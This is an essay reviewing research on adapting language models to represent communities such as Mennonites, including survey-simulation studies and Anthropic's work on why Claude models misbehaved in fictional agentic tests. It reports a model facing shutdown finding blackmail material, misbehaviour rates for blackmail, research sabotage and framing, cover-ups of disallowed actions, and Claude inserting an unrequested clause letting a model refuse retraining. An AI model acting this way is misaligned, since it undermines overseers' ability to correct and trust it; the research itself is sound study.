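One of the unseen questions asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, on a scale of 1 to 10, where 1 means never. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the eleven countries where interviewers had asked the question. Real answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also answered 1 every time. Ziaei takes this as a sign that chat training pushes models towards socially approved answers.

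That is plausible, but 1 is also the most common human answer worldwide, so a model that always guessed the most common answer would produce the same result. A model that favored the first number on a scale would too. To tell a moral default from a safe guess, researchers need questions where a community's most common answer differs from a chatbot's usual answer.

Ziaei also summarises two earlier studies relevant to unseen questions. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On studies outside the training set, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to people's answers than its base model's. Kim and Lee trained a model on the General Social Survey to predict individual opinions. It did well for years when a question had been left out of the survey, but less well on questions that had never been included. Both results are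 consistent with training that partly carries over to new questions, but less so as the questions become less familiar.

These studies suggest that common answers change most, but they do not show that common answers change *first*, because none of them followed a model's answers during training. In *Chronologic*, fine-tuning similarly changed GPT-4.1's style far more than its substance.

### Subjects the training material leaves out

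The best evidence that a model returns to its defaults in situations its training didn't cover comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, the model works on its own with access to email, learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and finds material it could use for blackmail. Nearly all the examples meant to teach Claude 4 good behaviour were ordinary conversations without tools such as email.

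Kutasov and colleagues think that, because these examples did not cover the situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. It also misbehaved less after training on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. This second finding is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the team changed the supposed default directly and the behaviour changed as a result. But the default here was a fictional character's conduct, and a default opinion about marriage or money might not work the same way.

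The team then compared several kinds of training material. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
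| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The training sets in the second and third rows used similar situations and showed the same good conduct. They differed mainly in that the answers in the third row discussed why the conduct was right. The set in the last row also used different situations, in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This set worked as well as one 28 times its size, and the model trained on it did best in a broader assessment of bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on cases like the tests, almost never committed blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than later models.

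The quality of the written answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no added training.

Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories, also worked. It cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Models learned the content better from the original documents than from versions the team had turned into questions and answers.

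These results suggest that a few essays on why Mennonites refuse to profit from war could do more to teach a model the church's values than thousands of correct answers about conscription. But Anthropic was teaching honesty and respect for rules, which most modern writing already endorses. Much less of the web supports the church's ban on oaths, and nobody has shown that explaining the reasons works as well for a minority view.

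Good results in such tests do not guarantee good conduct elsewhere. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports notable instances of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Such incidents can have several causes, so they are not direct evidence that a model reverted to its default values.

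### Narrow training with broad effects

Sometimes a model's default behaviour does not return even on topics the training material doesn't cover. The model that learned obsolete bird names began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI looked for a useful version of this effect by rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations.

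In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, rewarding traits such as truthfulness for 100 training steps. GPT-OSS-20B then improved on subjects outside its training and on general tests of alignment, and it was more robust when a prompt assigned it a hostile persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that the training examples were not good enough for those models, or that newer models had little room to improve.

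So the third premise describes a tendency with exceptions. Broad change is probably most likely when the examples point to a character the model can already imitate, such as a Victorian naturalist or a truthful assistant. This may not help a small community. If most of what the model has learned about Mennonites comes from outsiders, a few examples could lead it to apply an outsider's stereotype to every subject. Its answers on pensions would differ from the default ones but might be just as wrong.

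### Knowing a view without holding it

A model might also represent a view that it has not adopted, as a scholar of religion can explain a doctrine without believing it. Recent commercial models score highly on most of *Chronologic*, which makes this a serious possibility. Underwood and colleagues suggest that reflection might produce the first plausible historical chatbots. Gaps in the fine-tuning material would then matter less, because the model could work out an answer from what it learned in pretraining. If a user asked how a church that rejects war would regard an index fund, a strong model would probably mention the fund's shares in arms manufacturers.

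Ziaei's main experiment hardly tests this, since the models had to reply with a number, but a side experiment gives it some support. Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state how answers to the question about wife-beating would be distributed, and then drew answers from that distribution. This restored the spread of answers but lowered accuracy by 12 points. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because varied answers match individuals less often than the most common answer does. GPT-4o evidently had some information about the disagreement, but did not use it when answering for one person at a time.

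Knowledge of a community is not enough for a model to act on its behalf. A model could caricature a living church the way commercial models caricature the Victorians. It may also have the least knowledge of the groups that most need a special model. In Morris's poll, errors were larger for smaller groups.

Another problem arises when the question doesn't mention the community. A member who asks about a pension does not say that the church rejects war, so the model has to bring it up. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude, which answered questions about values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can learn to describe a character accurately and still not answer fully as that character.

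### Living communities and missing archives

Members of a living community, unlike the Victorians, can tell us whether a model represents them correctly. They can read its answers, reject some and explain why, and they can supply what brief descriptions leave out. Ziaei cites work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed people for two hours each and built a simulated respondent from each interview. The simulations reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

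This is the best reason to expect better results for living communities than for past ones. But interviews are expensive, and Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that members should explain their verdicts as well as give them. The members who volunteer may also be no more typical of their community than the men who wrote Victorian books were of theirs. A church's council and its teenagers might correct the same answer in opposite directions.

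The most serious difference from historical models is the amount of text available. Even a small vintage model such as Lüshi-1840 learned from thousands of books, and very few churches, villages or political movements have written anything close to that much. Developers building models for the rest have to adapt an existing model because they can't train one from scratch. They also have no equivalent of a vintage model to use as a standard for measuring how much of the modern model remains after adaptation, so they have to use the community's own answers instead.

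Representing a living community is easier in one respect than representing a past era, because the model does not have to forget anything. Mennonites in 2026 can read the same websites as everyone else, so recent knowledge is not a fault in a model of their community. They may also agree with a chatbot about most things, and the model's default opinions are faults only where members reject them.

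Builders may want to keep some of a model's defaults even where members of the group being modeled disagree with them. A survey simulator has to reproduce Kenyan answers about wife-beating to be any good, but an adviser for Kenyan couples that did the same would tell some husbands that violence is acceptable. Because the two products need different targets, the builder has to choose one before deciding what counts as a failure.

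### Checks a builder can run

The most useful check compares familiar subjects with new ones. Before training, the builder collects questions on which most members of the community disagree with the unadapted model. Questions on which they agree cannot reveal a reversion. The builder then leaves some subjects out of the training material entirely, and members search the material for anything that bears on those subjects. After training, the result is

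carry-over = (d₀ − d_new) / (d₀ − d_familiar)

Here d₀ is the share of default answers before adaptation, which should be about the same for both groups of questions. The other two terms are the shares after adaptation, on new and familiar subjects. A value of 1 means adaptation worked equally well on both, and 0 means the model reverted completely on new subjects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Mennonite model gave the default answer to 90% of questions before training. After training, it gives that answer to 10% of questions about war and oaths, which the training covered, and 60% of questions about money and work, which are new subjects. The rate fell by 80 points on the trained subjects and 30 on the new ones, so carry-over is 30/80, or about 0.38. With 100 questions on new subjects, the 60% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so a dozen questions would not be enough.

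Several other checks need only the finished model and some help from members:

- Change the order of the answers and reverse any numbered scale. If the results change, the model is partly responding to the layout.
- Compare the spread of answers with members' own, separately for men and women, young and old. Include "don't know" as an answer. Compare the model's accuracy with that of a rule that always gives the community's most common answer.
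- Replace the community's name with another one, much as the *Chronologic* team shuffled its descriptions of writers. If a swap makes no difference, the model is ignoring the description.
- Leave the community's name out of some questions, and ask both what members think and what the model thinks.
- Use more than survey questions. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 300 written dilemmas, and a model that will act for people also needs tests in which it acts.
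- Ask in the languages that members speak. Ziaei's prompts were all in English. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a wider design, with 101 questions, thirteen countries and seven interview languages.
- Include ordinary tasks, such as planning a household budget. Underwood and colleagues cite a review of more than 90 datasets and tests of culture that found a heavy emphasis on values, food, kinship terms and etiquette, where a model can do well by repeating stereotypes.

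Builders who use a modern model to write training material should have a person read it. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested exception that let a model refuse to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The model trained on these documents never consented to objectionable retraining, although the same method had worked for other unusual beliefs. Lundqvist calls this evidence highly anecdotal, and the exception may not have caused the failure. The exception was a single sentence in the instructions for generating the documents, and a reader could have removed it before training.
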